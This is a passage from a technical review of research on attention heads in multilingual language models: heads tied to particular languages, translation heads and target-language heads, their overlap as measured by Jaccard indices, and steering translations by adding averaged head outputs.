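They computed the score on Wikipedia text in Aya 23 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, using several hundred thousand tokens per language. They tested ten languages in Aya, ten in Llama and seven in Mistral. In every language, a few heads had high scores and most had scores near zero. For each language, they took the top 2 per cent of heads (about 20 in Aya) and left out any that ranked high in all the languages.

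To test these heads, the researchers switched them off and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The table gives the languages with the largest and smallest proportional increases in perplexity for each model.

| Model and language | All heads on | Random heads off | Language-specific heads off | Increase over all heads on |
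|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 | 63% |
| Aya 23 8B, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 | 117% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 | 20% |
| Mistral 7B, Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 | 77% |
| Mistral 7B, English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 | 13% |

Disabling Aya's Chinese heads raises its loss on Chinese text by about 0.49 per token, some fifteen times as much as disabling the same number of random heads. In all three models, disabling a language's heads raises the loss least for English. The models may spread their processing of English over more heads, or rely on shared heads that the 2 per cent list leaves out, but Liu and colleagues don't test either explanation.

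Random heads are a weak comparison because most heads matter little for anything. A method that only found the heads that matter most overall would also beat a random choice. A better test is to switch off the heads for one language and measure the damage to the others. Liu and colleagues did this for every pair of languages. For almost every language, switching off its own heads did the most damage. So the Chinese list does contain something particular to Chinese.

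### Language-general heads

Some heads score high in every language. To find them, Liu and colleagues listed the top 4 per cent of heads for each language in Aya and the top 19 per cent in Llama, then kept the heads that appeared on all ten lists. These made up about 1 per cent of all heads in Aya and 5 per cent in Llama, or roughly a quarter of each language's list. If the ten rankings were unrelated, almost no head would appear on all ten lists.

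They tested these language-general heads on summarisation rather than perplexity. The models summarised 500 BBC news articles per language, and BERTScore, a measure from 0 to 100 that compares the meanings of words in two texts, rated each summary against a reference. In Aya the average over seven languages was 78.5 with all heads on, 77.7 with random heads off and 66.2 with the general heads off. In Llama the figures were 66.3, 66.8 and 49.6. (The prose of the paper puts Llama's drop at 19.2 points, but its table gives 16.7, and the scores for the seven languages average to the table's figures.)

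The averages combine quite different results across languages. Without its general heads, Aya's score on Indonesian falls from 68.3 to 47.9, but on Hindi only from 85.7 to 84.0. Llama loses 32.7 points on Vietnamese and 8.2 on English. So a head can rank high in every language but matter much more in some than in others. Some of the summaries also became repetitive or nonsensical, so the drop in score isn't enough to identify which function the model lost.

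Some of the heads that retrieve facts from a long text are also shared across languages, while others are specific to one. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, hid a sentence in a long stretch of Wikipedia text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. They counted a head as a retrieval head if, as the model wrote the answer, the head's strongest attention fell often enough on the token being copied. They repeated the search in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, 57.6 per cent of the retrieval heads appeared in all five languages and 13.3 per cent in only one. In Microsoft's Phi 3.5, the figures were 41.5 and 25.9 per cent, and most of the single-language heads were English.

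### Testing one head at a time in English and Hindi

Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, looked for heads in Aya 23 8B that could be removed when a user doesn't need a particular language. Naufil switched off one head at a time, ran the model on 500 questions about short passages in English and the same 500 in Hindi, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge the answers. To save time, Naufil tested only the last dozen or so layers, 20 to 32. Some heads affected accuracy only in English, some only in Hindi, some in both, and some in neither.

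The grouping is much less solid than the one by Liu and colleagues. Any change in accuracy, up or down, seems to count, even a difference of one question out of 500 (0.2 points). Only 12 heads ended up in the group that affects neither language. In one worked example, the model is asked which substance poses the greater risk and correctly answers "insoluble uranium compounds", but switching off any one of eight heads, spread over seven layers, changes the answer to "soluble uranium compounds". It seems more likely that the model was close to undecided on this question than that eight heads share a special function. In another example, switching off head 1 of layer 21, which is on the Hindi-only list, corrected the model's answer to an English question about a treaty. The head's gains and losses in English presumably cancelled out over the 500 questions.

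The study also can't show which heads choose the output language. The prompt told the model to answer in the language of the passage, but the judge's instructions covered only whether the answer had the right meaning, so a correct answer in English to a Hindi question could still have earned the point.

### Heads that write to language features

The search for language-specific parts of a model began with neurons, the individual units of the networks that process each position in the text separately. According to Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), Tang and colleagues (2024) found that switching a small fraction of neurons on or off could change the language a model uses.

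Saha and colleagues argue that single neurons are poor targets because one neuron can respond to language, topic and style together. Later work has therefore turned to features. Researchers extract these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as French text.

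Another way to find heads is through features. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, used dictionaries of 16,384 features per layer for Google's Gemma 2 9B. They ran the model on 1,000 English sentences and their translations into Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French, and selected the features whose activity differed most between English and each other language. Because the residual stream is a sum that includes each head's output, they could measure a head's contribution to a feature as the dot product of the head's output with the feature's direction. They did this on 50 sentences per language.

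In layer 29, head 12 contributed far more than any other head to each of the four language features when the text was in that language. Its dot product was 18.61 for the Chinese feature on Chinese text and 20.82 for the French feature on French text. It did not dominate when the text was in a different language from the feature, so it seems to pass on the language of the text. Head 1 had a similar role in layer 23. Layer 30 had no such head, and its language features came mostly from what layer 29 had written to the residual stream.

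Liu and colleagues' results suggest that different languages use different heads, while Chou and colleagues found one head that serves four languages. The two findings are compatible, because a head that signals a text's language matters in every language and would fall into the language-general group or below the cutoff. Chou and colleagues call this part of their work correlational, and their data don't show whether head 12 creates the language signal or responds to an existing one. The features do affect the output, since raising a single one made English prompts continue in Chinese 97.8 per cent of the time, according to fastText.

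### Processing a language and choosing it

A model can understand a language without answering in it. When Liu and colleagues gave Mistral 7B a Thai news article and asked it in Thai for a summary, it wrote in English that African twin girls joined at the head had been separated after 18 hours of surgery. The model had evidently understood the article. So a head that helps the model read Thai does not necessarily make it answer in Thai.

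Searching for heads with text in a single language makes it hard to separate the two functions. In the middle of a Hindi article, the preceding text already shows that the next word will be in Hindi. Heads that handle Hindi grammar, vocabulary or spelling lower the loss on this text. A head that only signals that the text is Hindi also lowers it, because without that head the model might give more probability to English words. LAHIS gives both kinds of head a high score.

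Liu and colleagues showed that some of their heads act on what the model reads. In one example, they told the models in Chinese that a person named Alice is a scientist and in Hindi that she is a teacher, and asked about her in English. Aya first answered "teacher", but when they strengthened the Chinese heads or weakened the Hindi ones, it answered "scientist". Both answers are in English, so the interventions changed which statement the model relied on but not the output language. Over 450 to 720 prompts per language, such interventions raised the models' preference for the favoured statement by about 10 percentage points. However, the same heads can also affect the output language, since switching off English heads stops Mistral from summarising foreign-language articles in English.

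Two designs come closer to isolating the choice of output language without using a translation task. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) describes a patching experiment on plain text. The clean input has a context in French, German, Italian or Spanish, and the corrupted input has a context in English. In both, the continuation is in the language of the clean context. If patching a head restores the right continuation, that head must carry information about the language of the context. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the same few heads stood out for all four languages. This is what one would expect of heads that carry the choice of language, and it differs from the separate lists that LAHIS produces.

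Saha and colleagues score features in Llama 3 8B on selectivity and lift. Selectivity is how much more active a feature is on Hindi prompts than on English prompts with the same meaning. To measure lift, they raise the feature slightly on prompts that don't specify a language and record how far the first three output tokens shift from English towards Hindi. The final score is the product of the two, with negative values set to zero, so a feature that responds to Hindi without making the model write it scores zero. The same method would work for heads, though lift depends on good lists of Hindi and English tokens, and equivalent lists are harder to make for Spanish, which shares an alphabet and many word pieces with English.

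### Where each kind of head sits

The different kinds of head also tend to appear at different depths. Patel and colleagues searched the same model for both retrieval heads and "retrieval-transition heads". To find the second kind, they gave the model a long text in English and had it answer in another language. A head qualified if it attended to the English word whose translation the model was writing. In Qwen2.5 7B, the 15 strongest retrieval heads and the 15 strongest retrieval-transition heads had only 2 heads in common in English, 2 in German, 2 in Swahili, 6 in Chinese and none in Afrikaans.

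| Kind of head | Model | Where the main heads are |
|---|---|---|
| Important for predicting text in a language (Liu and colleagues) | Aya 23 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B | Mostly the lower layers |
| Target-language heads (Lasnier and colleagues) | Gemma 3 4B, English to French | Layers 17 and 24 of 34 |
| Target-language heads (Lasnier and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B, English to Chinese | Layers 12, 14, 16 and 30 of 32 |
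| Sensitive to the language of the context (*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*) | An 8-billion-parameter model | Later layers |
| Contribute to language features (Chou and colleagues) | Gemma 2 9B | Layers 23 and 29 of 42 |
| Retrieval-transition heads (Patel and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | Layers 14 to 23 of 28 |
| Retrieval heads (Patel and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | Mostly the last layers |

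Heads that matter for predicting text in a language sit mostly near the input, while heads that carry the output language sit from the middle layers onwards. This makes sense if the early layers do language-specific work, such as joining pieces of words into words. But searching with text in one language doesn't always lead to early layers, since the retrieval heads were also found this way and sit near the end. The result depends as much on the measure as on the text. The loss on a whole article reflects how much a head helps with every token, while the retrieval score reflects only copying.

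A model has information about the language of a text long before most target-language heads act. *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can read the language from the model's internal vectors immediately after the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports that sixteen heads set the language of the answer in a model that answers questions about images. By layer 4, before any of these heads acts, the last token of the prompt already carries most of the information about which language to answer in. The heads may therefore be passing on a decision that the model could already make from its early layers.

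The depth at which the output language becomes fixed also varies with the language. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered two small models and found that switching from English to Chinese was hard in early layers and easy in later ones, while switching from English to Spanish became possible at earlier layers. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) places a general switch to English at layers 15 and 16, and the choice of a particular other language at layer 24. Saha and colleagues, by contrast, steer towards Hindi and Spanish in the low to middle layers. A head's layer number alone is therefore poor evidence of what the head does.

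Running both searches on one model would be a more direct test. Liu and colleagues and Lasnier and colleagues both studied Llama 3.2 3B, so one could compare their lists head by head. Lasnier and colleagues compared their heads with three earlier lists, but all three came from work on translation.

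## How far the two groups of heads overlap

The two corruptions give two rankings of the same heads, one by how well each head restores the output language and one by how well it restores the match in meaning. In Gemma 3 12B, a few heads rank high on both, so the two functions do not use entirely separate heads. These shared heads are a minority of the top heads in each ranking, but there are far more of them than chance would produce.

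### Mostly the same heads in every direction

Lasnier and colleagues report that only 5 to 10 of the hundreds of heads in Gemma 3 12B do markedly more than the rest to recover the right token. The scores for a single translation direction look much like the average over all 20, so largely the same heads matter for English to Hindi as for Japanese to English. In the Qwen3 models, one head stands out for the output language, whether that language is French, Chinese or Arabic, and the pattern is similar in the Llama 3.2 models. The results for Gemma 3 27B look like those for the 12B model, but they cover only English to French and back.

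The exceptions are very small models, Swahili in Qwen3, output in English, and translation to or from Wolof in Gemma 3 12B. In these cases the model is either weak or needs little help. When a corruption changes little, no head has much to restore, so low scores are poor evidence that other heads have taken over. The Wolof result is the most informative because the highest-scoring heads are still largely the ones found for languages with far more training data, so the model seems to send a weaker signal through the usual heads.

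The number of important heads depends on the threshold used. Zhang and colleagues, who worked on single words, found that under 5 per cent of heads were important, which in Llama 2 7B could mean up to 51 heads. Their threshold was low, a 1 per cent change in the correct token's logit. Lasnier and colleagues counted only heads that clearly stood out from the others.

### What an index of 0.13 means

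To measure the overlap between the two functions, Lasnier and colleagues take the top 5 per cent of heads from each ranking and calculate the Jaccard index. For Gemma 3 12B it is 0.13. The index can be converted into a number of heads. If each list has k heads and s of them are on both, then

J = s / (2k − s), and so s = 2kJ / (1 + J)

The paper reports that the model has 1,024 heads, which makes each list 51 heads long. The formula then gives s = 102 × 0.13 / 1.13 = 11.7, so about 12 heads are on both lists. Two random lists of 51 would share 51 × 51 / 1,024 = 2.5 heads on average.

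The total of 1,024 heads appears to be wrong for Gemma 3 12B, though it is correct for Llama 2 7B, which Lasnier and colleagues also studied. The Hugging Face configuration file of a model derived from Gemma 3 12B lists 48 layers of 16 heads, or 768 in all. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) also lists 16 heads per layer for Gemma 3 12B. The table repeats the calculation with both totals.

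| | 1,024 heads | 768 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each top 5% list | 51 | 38 |
| Heads on both lists, from J = 0.13 | 12 | 9 |
| Proportion of each list | 24% | 24% |
| Heads on both lists by chance | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Index expected by chance | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The correction hardly affects the conclusion. The sets are mostly distinct, with about three quarters of the heads on each list appearing only there. But the overlap is nearly five times what chance would give, and two random lists of 38 would share nine or more heads only about 4 times in 100,000. The correction does affect a smaller claim by Lasnier and colleagues, that the 5 to 10 heads that stand out make up less than 1 per cent of the total. Ten heads out of 768 are 1.3 per cent.

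The overlap may exceed chance partly because the chance figure assumes that every head is equally likely to make a list, while some heads probably do little under either corruption. If only half the heads could make a list, two random lists would share about 3.8 heads on average, which is still well short of nine. The rest of the overlap could come from heads that respond to any regularity in the worked examples, whether in language or meaning, or from heads that carry both kinds of information at once. The index can't distinguish these two cases.

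The overlap index also doesn't show where the common heads rank in each list. Nine common heads near the top of both lists would undermine the claim that the sets are separate, but they would matter little near the bottom. Only 5 to 10 of the 38 heads in each list stand out. The rest have modest scores, and their order might well change with a different set of prompts. Random changes of this kind would push the index towards the chance value, so the true overlap could be somewhat higher than 0.13.

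The index is typically below 0.2 across the other models and directions. At that level, two lists of 38 heads share at most 12 heads, about a third of each list.

In the appendix, Lasnier and colleagues write of the Gemma 3 results that "language heads and translation heads largely overlap", which, taken literally, contradicts the index of 0.13. They probably mean that the same heads recur across translation directions, which is what the rest of the sentence is about. The target-language heads for French are largely the same as those for Arabic, and translation heads are also largely shared between the two. Later in the appendix, they describe the two kinds of heads as "mostly disjoint sets".

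### Overlap between translation directions

Two other groups have measured how much the important heads overlap between languages. Zhang and colleagues compared the crucial heads for different language pairs in Llama 2 7B. Pairs with the same source or target language shared over 60 per cent of them, and reversed pairs, such as Chinese to English and English to Chinese, shared over 70 per cent. Laiyk and colleagues listed the top ten heads for each of three directions, English to French, German and Spanish, and counted the heads that were on all three lists.

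| Comparison | Model | Heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| Target-language heads with translation heads (Lasnier and colleagues) | Gemma 3 12B | About 24% |
| Crucial heads for two pairs with the same source or target (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | Over 60% |
| Crucial heads for a pair and its reverse (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | Over 70% |
| Translation heads for three directions out of English (Laiyk and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B | 8 of 10 |
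| Same | Llama 3.2 3B | 7 of 10 |
| Same | Tiny Aya | 6 of 10 |

The rows differ in method and list length, but the gap is large enough that this probably doesn't matter. Changing the languages leaves most of the important heads in place, while changing the function replaces about three quarters of them. Two lists of equal length that share 60 per cent of their heads have a Jaccard index of 0.43, more than three times the 0.13 between the two functions.

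The most surprising figure is for reversed pairs, which have more heads in common than pairs that share only one language. Zhang and colleagues' prompts pick up target-language heads along with translation heads, and reversing a pair changes the output language. If each target-language head served one language, the reversal should replace those heads. The same heads probably signal different languages at different times.

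Laiyk and colleagues required a head to be on three lists, not just two, which makes their test stricter. But the test is easy in another way, because French, German and Spanish are related European languages written in the Latin alphabet, and the source was always English. Lasnier and colleagues studied 20 directions, which include Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Swahili, so their results are better evidence that distant languages use the same heads, though they compared score maps instead of counting shared heads.

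A list of heads made for a base model may not carry over to a later model built on it. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their search on a copy of Llama 2 7B after further pre-training on a billion tokens of web text, the set of crucial heads changed considerably. The set barely changed in a copy fine-tuned on example translations.

### Heads that one search finds and another misses

Llama 2 7B is the only model in which three research groups have searched for translation-related heads. The table compares the earlier findings with the results Lasnier and colleagues get when they apply their two corruptions to English–Chinese translation. Layer and head numbers start at zero, so layer 31 is the last.

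| Head | Place in the earlier search | Result with the two corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, head 8 | First for Zhang and colleagues | Score close to zero |
| Layer 30, head 18 | Top five for Zhang and colleagues | Target-language head |
| Layer 14, head 10 | Top five for Zhang and colleagues | Target-language head |
| Layer 12, head 17 | Top five for Zhang and colleagues | Target-language head |
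| Layer 16, head 26 | Top five for Zhang and colleagues | Target-language head |
| Layer 15, head 9 | Eighth for Zhang and colleagues | Third translation head |
| Layer 9, head 25 | Top five for Wang and colleagues | Top-five translation head |
| Layer 12, head 15 | Top five for Wang and colleagues | Top-five translation head |
| Layer 12, head 28 | Top five for Wang and colleagues | Top-five translation head |

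Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both searched the same model for the heads that matter for translation, but their top-five lists share at most two heads. Most of this disagreement arises because one search found mainly target-language heads and the other found mainly translation heads. This is good evidence for the distinction between the two kinds, because neither of these earlier groups was looking for it.

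The table also shows that four heads were important both with Zhang and colleagues' labels, which name the language, and with Lasnier and colleagues' worked examples. These heads seem to carry the output language in both cases, which eases the worry that target-language heads found from worked examples might do nothing when the prompt only names the language.

#### The head in the last layer

Lasnier and colleagues do not explain why head 8 of layer 31 scores so low, but differences between the methods suggest two possible reasons.

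One difference is that Lasnier and colleagues average the head output they insert, which removes anything specific to one sentence. Suppose head 8 boosts the particular Chinese word the model is about to write, such as 云 for "cloud" or 花 for "flower". Its average output would mix many words and help with none of them. Zhang and colleagues keep the word "cloud" in both prompts and do not average in this way, so a head like this could still score high in their test.

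The two studies also used different measures. Zhang and colleagues recorded the correct token's logit, while Lasnier and colleagues recorded its log-probability. A head that raises the logits of all tokens by the same amount changes the logit but not the log-probability. The head's position may have helped too, because a head in the last layer has no later heads to act through, so path patching captures all of its influence.

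#### Heads sorted by where they look

Zhang and colleagues also sorted their crucial heads by the tokens each head draws on, and found three roles. A head can give a token a large attention weight and copy very little from it, so they combined the weights with the vectors that the head copies. They looked at the result at the last position of the prompt, just before the model writes its answer.

- Source heads draw mainly on the word to be translated, such as "cloud".
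- Indicator heads draw on labels such as "English" and 中文, and on punctuation such as the colon.
- Positional heads draw on neighbouring tokens and spread their attention more evenly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep track of context and grammatical agreement.

They then averaged the patterns over 100 prompts for translation between Chinese and English, and the three roles remained distinct.

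Indicator heads may not be the same as target-language heads, and source heads may not be the same as translation heads. A translation head could get its instruction from the worked examples without attending to the source word, and an indicator head that attends to the label 中文 could be setting the output language, translating, or both. Zhang and colleagues cite head 26 of layer 16 as an example of heads active when information about the source word reaches the rest of the network, whereas Lasnier and colleagues classify it as a target-language head. Both descriptions may be right, since a head can draw on several tokens, but a head's attention pattern is not a reliable guide to its function.

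#### Token alignment heads

Lasnier and colleagues' lists include none of the heads found in another recent study, *Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026). That study looked for heads that connect each word of a translation with the word it translates, and found a few in every model it examined. These heads were largely the same across language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation performance, while removing random other heads had little effect. During pre-training, the number of alignment heads grew quickly, levelled off, and then fell as the model pruned some of them.

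*AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. To choose attention heads, the system uses the same score as Liu, Han and colleagues. A separate language model first matches the words in a set of translations with the words in their sources. Each head's score is how often its strongest attention falls on the matching source word. The system keeps the eight highest-scoring heads for each language pair, and in its Gemma model these lie close together in the late layers.

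Lasnier and colleagues looked for the alignment heads of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model among the heads they had identified and did not find them. They attribute this to the different aims of the two searches. That explanation is fair, because neither of their corruptions changes the sentence to be translated, so an alignment head can be essential to translation and still score close to zero in their search.

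The retrieval-transition heads of Patel and colleagues, which attend to an English word while the model writes its translation, are much closer to alignment heads. The choice of aligner has little effect on which heads this kind of search finds, and the languages seem to matter more. When Patel and colleagues matched words with GPT-4.1 and with a Qwen3 model, 13 of the top 15 heads for Chinese were the same. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, these heads are mostly English ones, so the sharing across languages that the other studies report may not extend to every kind of head.

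### What the two kinds of head write

Lists of heads show which heads matter but not whether a head writes the same thing each time. To find out, Lasnier and colleagues took the top translation head and the top target-language head in Gemma 3 12B, averaged each head's output over the clean prompts for each direction, and compared the averages by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Vectors inside a language model often point in roughly the same direction for reasons unrelated to the task, so a high similarity can be meaningless. The baseline is therefore the average output of the same heads over 1,000 random prompts from a collection of educational web pages.

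For the translation head, the averages for different translation directions generally have similarities of 0.7 to 0.9 with each other and close to zero with the baseline. The head writes a similar vector for English to Hindi and for French to English, and it doesn't write that vector on ordinary text. Directions that share a source or target language reach about 0.9. At a similarity of 0.9, 81 per cent of one vector's squared length lies along the other, and at 0.7 only 49 per cent does. The head may therefore also carry some information about the languages, and the higher similarity between directions that share a language suggests that it does.

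By contrast, the target-language head's averages are most similar when the target languages match. Otherwise, their similarity falls to about the baseline, except for Japanese and Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish, and Spanish and French, which are related or share characters. So the important heads stay largely the same across translation directions, but the output of the top target-language head depends on the target language.

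The evidence for matching targets comes only from the ten directions into English, which form 45 pairs. English is on one side of all 20 directions, so every other language is the target of only one. The comparison therefore can't show whether the head writes the same vector for French when the source is English as when it is Hindi. English is also the output language for which these heads matter least.

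Directions involving Wolof have the lowest similarities for both heads, about 0.3 below the others. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor Wolof. The heads that score highest for Wolof are mostly the usual ones, but the vectors they write are less similar to those for other languages.

Lasnier and colleagues also decoded the average outputs into words using the model's unembedding matrix, this time in Gemma 3 4B. The table shows some of the top 20 tokens for each head.

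| Direction | Top translation head | Top target-language head |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | í, Pérez, =, Pokémon, ización | French, Québec, France, pour, ou |
| English to Swahili | =, impactful, 에서, за, And | Tanzania, Kenya, African, Malawi, Nigeria |
| English to Chinese | Sociedad, Chiến, за, Employees, Bronx | 其他 ("other"), 可以 ("can"), 此外 ("besides") |
| English to Portuguese | í, =, Pérez, impactful, ización | Brazilian, Portugal, São, soccer, Chilean |

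The target-language head gives tokens tied to the output language, but not always words in that language. For Chinese they are mostly common Chinese words. For Swahili they are mostly English names for African countries and their people, including Nigeria, where Swahili is not a main language. The Portuguese list includes "Chilean", although Chileans speak Spanish. The vector seems to represent a region and the things associated with it, and later layers may have to derive the output language from that.

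The translation head decodes to a mixture of scripts and word fragments with no obvious theme, and many of the same tokens recur across directions. The equals sign appears for four of the five directions that Lasnier and colleagues decoded, but alongside unrelated tokens such as "Pokémon" and "impactful", so it is not a clear sign that the head signals equivalence. The recurrence is consistent with the high cosine similarities. The tokens aren't tied to any one language, but this is weaker evidence that the head carries no information about the output language, because the English–French function vector that Todd and colleagues built also decoded to nonsense and still made the model produce French words.

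## Steering a small share of heads to produce a translation

Lasnier and colleagues test whether a vector that decodes to "French" and "Québec" also affects what the model writes. They add the average head outputs to a run whose prompt does not ask for a translation. The prompt shows the source sentence after a Q and leaves a blank after an A, with no examples, instruction or language names.

### Building the vectors

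Lasnier and colleagues select a share of heads from the top of each ranking. In Gemma 3 12B, 1 per cent is about eight heads per ranking. They rerun the model on the clean prompts, each followed by the opening tokens of the reference translation, and average over the prompts each selected head's output at the last token.

A head first computes its output as a short list of numbers. A matrix called the output projection then turns the list into a vector as long as the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, the list has 128 numbers and the stream has 4,096. The steering vector for head j of layer ℓ is

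v(ℓ,j) = W(ℓ,j) ā(ℓ,j)

where ā(ℓ,j) is the average and W(ℓ,j) is the output projection. During generation, the stream after layer ℓ becomes

h(ℓ) + α Σ v(ℓ,j)

where the sum covers the chosen heads in that layer and α is the amplification factor. Each head still writes its usual output, and the vector comes on top of it. The model gets the same vectors for every token it generates, whatever the source sentence.

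Lasnier and colleagues obtain language vectors from the target-language heads and equivalence vectors from the translation heads. These names reflect how they selected the heads, and the vectors may contain more than the names suggest. Both kinds are averages over the same clean prompts, where every answer is in the right language and matches its source. The corrupted prompts help select the heads but are not included in the averages.

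The function vectors of Todd and colleagues are sums of such averages, added at a single layer. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors worked in other models but had not yet triggered tasks in Gemma 3. That study added the vector only at the last token of the prompt. Lasnier and colleagues add each head's vector at its own layer and repeat it for every token, which may be why they succeed with the same family of models. The two studies also use different tasks, so this explanation is untested. But in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that spreading a vector over several layers helped with classifying emotions in text.

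The number of worked examples used to build the vectors also affects the translations. Lasnier and colleagues built vectors from prompts with up to 50 examples and steered 1 per cent of each group of heads in Gemma 3 12B. BLEU scores varied with the number of examples in the same way as in ordinary prompting, except for a small drop at the highest numbers. The researchers suggest that a fixed set of vectors can hold only a limited amount of the information in the examples.

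### How many heads it takes

To see how many heads are needed, Lasnier and colleagues vary the share of target-language heads and the share of translation heads separately, and score the translations for every combination. They test on 1,012 FLORES-200 sentences that they did not use to find the heads or build the vectors. They compare the results with those of the same model given an instruction that names the two languages.

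In Gemma 3 12B, steering 1 per cent of the heads in each group matches or beats the instruction. It averages 34.9 BLEU and 4.7 on MetricX-24 (lower is better) across the ten directions out of English. Steering only one group gives low scores out of English, no matter how many of its heads are included.

Lasnier and colleagues compare these averages with 37.51 BLEU and 4.06 on MetricX-24 for ordinary prompting with five worked examples, and describe the gap as only 2.6 BLEU points and 0.6 MetricX points. The figures are not quite comparable, because the five-example averages cover all 20 directions, including the ten into English, which Lasnier and colleagues note are easier. The five-example BLEU average for the directions out of English is therefore probably below 37.51, and the true gap probably smaller than 2.6 points.

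The results for smaller Gemma 3 models depend on how well each model follows an instruction. The table gives each model's five-example scores as a guide to how well it can translate.

| Model | BLEU with five examples | MetricX-24 with five examples | Steering compared with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.51 | 4.06 | Equal or better with 1% of each group |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.15 | 4.79 | Competitive, especially into English |
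| Gemma 3 1B | 24.55 | 7.29 | Competitive, especially into English |
| Gemma 3 270M | 12.15 | 13.55 | Much better on every metric |

The 270M model gains the most from steering because it has trouble following instructions. But its translations are poor even with five examples, so outperforming the instruction prompt is an easy test. Steering can make a model translate but can't supply Hindi vocabulary it hasn't learned.

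These experiments don't include a comparison with random vectors. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) does, and found that steering towards the right language raised the average score over 12 languages by 4.9 points, to 65.87, while random vectors of the same length raised it by 1.4 points. A random vector is very unlikely to make a model translate an English sentence into Hindi, so the missing comparison doesn't undermine the main result of Lasnier and colleagues. It would matter more for small differences between shares of heads.

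### Share and strength

The best amplification factor is larger when fewer heads are steered. Lasnier and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, translating from English into French and Swahili. The useful range was 0.5 to 3. Negative factors, which subtract the vectors, were extremely disruptive.

Steering fewer heads requires a larger factor, as an invented example shows. Suppose four heads push the stream towards French by 6, 3, 2 and 1 units when the prompt contains French examples, and the model needs all 12 units to write French. Steering all four heads works with a factor of 1. Steering the top two supplies 9 units, so the factor must be about 1.33, and steering only the top head requires a factor of 2.

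A larger factor also amplifies everything else in the chosen heads' averages, and the added vector takes up more of the stream. Models such as Gemma rescale the stream before each layer processes it, so a very long added vector shrinks everything else, including the content of the source sentence. If the stream has length 100 and the vector has length 10 and points in an unrelated direction, the vector accounts for 1 per cent of the squared length at a factor of 1, 8 per cent at a factor of 3, and half at a factor of 10. Lasnier and colleagues found that increasing the factor eventually breaks the model.

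A factor of 1 has a natural meaning in their method, since it adds as much as the head writes on average when the prompt has worked examples. They use it for the main results in Gemma 3 12B. Laiyk and colleagues set the strength relative to the stream instead, because the stream tends to grow longer in later layers:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + α |h(ℓ)| v/|v|

With this rule, a factor of 0.1 always adds a vector one tenth as long as the stream, whatever the vector's original length, so the same factor is comparable across layers.

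### Steering only one group

If the two groups had cleanly separate functions, steering only the translation heads should give an accurate translation with no preference for French, and steering only the target-language heads should give French text with no particular relation to the source. Lasnier and colleagues print five English sentences and Gemma 3 12B's outputs when they steer 1 per cent of one group, with French as the intended language.

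| English sentence | Translation heads only | Target-language heads only |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's naval blockade of Germany | French translation | "Vrai" |
| Cutting carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP | Chinese translation | French translation |
| No figure set for the cuts | Chinese translation | French translation |
| The Indian government's response to an outbreak | Spanish translation | French translation |
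| Simon's work before *The Simpsons* | French translation | "Vrai" |

In all five examples, steering one of the two groups of heads was enough to produce a full French translation. The translation heads were enough in two examples and the target-language heads in the other three. The examples also include good translations in the wrong language and French that ignores the source, which are the failures the theory predicts. Lasnier and colleagues chose these sentences to illustrate failures, so the counts aren't estimates of how often each outcome occurs.

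One explanation is that each kind of vector carries some of the other's signal. A target-language head's average comes from prompts full of correct translations, so it could include part of the signal for translating. The translation heads' averages come from prompts full of French, so they could include part of the signal for French. The nine or so heads in the top 5 per cent of both rankings would be obvious candidates for carrying both signals, if any of them are also in the top 1 per cent.

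Perfectly clean vectors could also produce these outputs. A French answer to an English statement is likely to be either a comment on it or a translation of it, and the model may produce the translation without being told to. "Vrai" makes sense if the model treats the statement after the Q as a true-or-false question. A model that has to translate without a specified target language must still translate into some language, and French, Spanish and Chinese are all common in training data.

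Counting how many steered outputs are in each language would help to choose between these explanations. If equivalence vectors from English–French prompts produced French much more often than vectors from English–Swahili prompts, they would have to contain some information about French. Lasnier and colleagues measure language accuracy when they remove heads but not when they steer them. Their BLEU scores can't fill this gap, because the wrong language and the wrong meaning both lower the score.

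### Swapping the equivalence vectors

The recombination test measures how much the language content of the equivalence vectors matters. For each of the 20 translation directions, Lasnier and colleagues combine that direction's language vectors with the equivalence vectors from each direction in turn. They steer 1 per cent of each group of heads in Gemma 3 12B and score the output against references in the target language of the language vectors.

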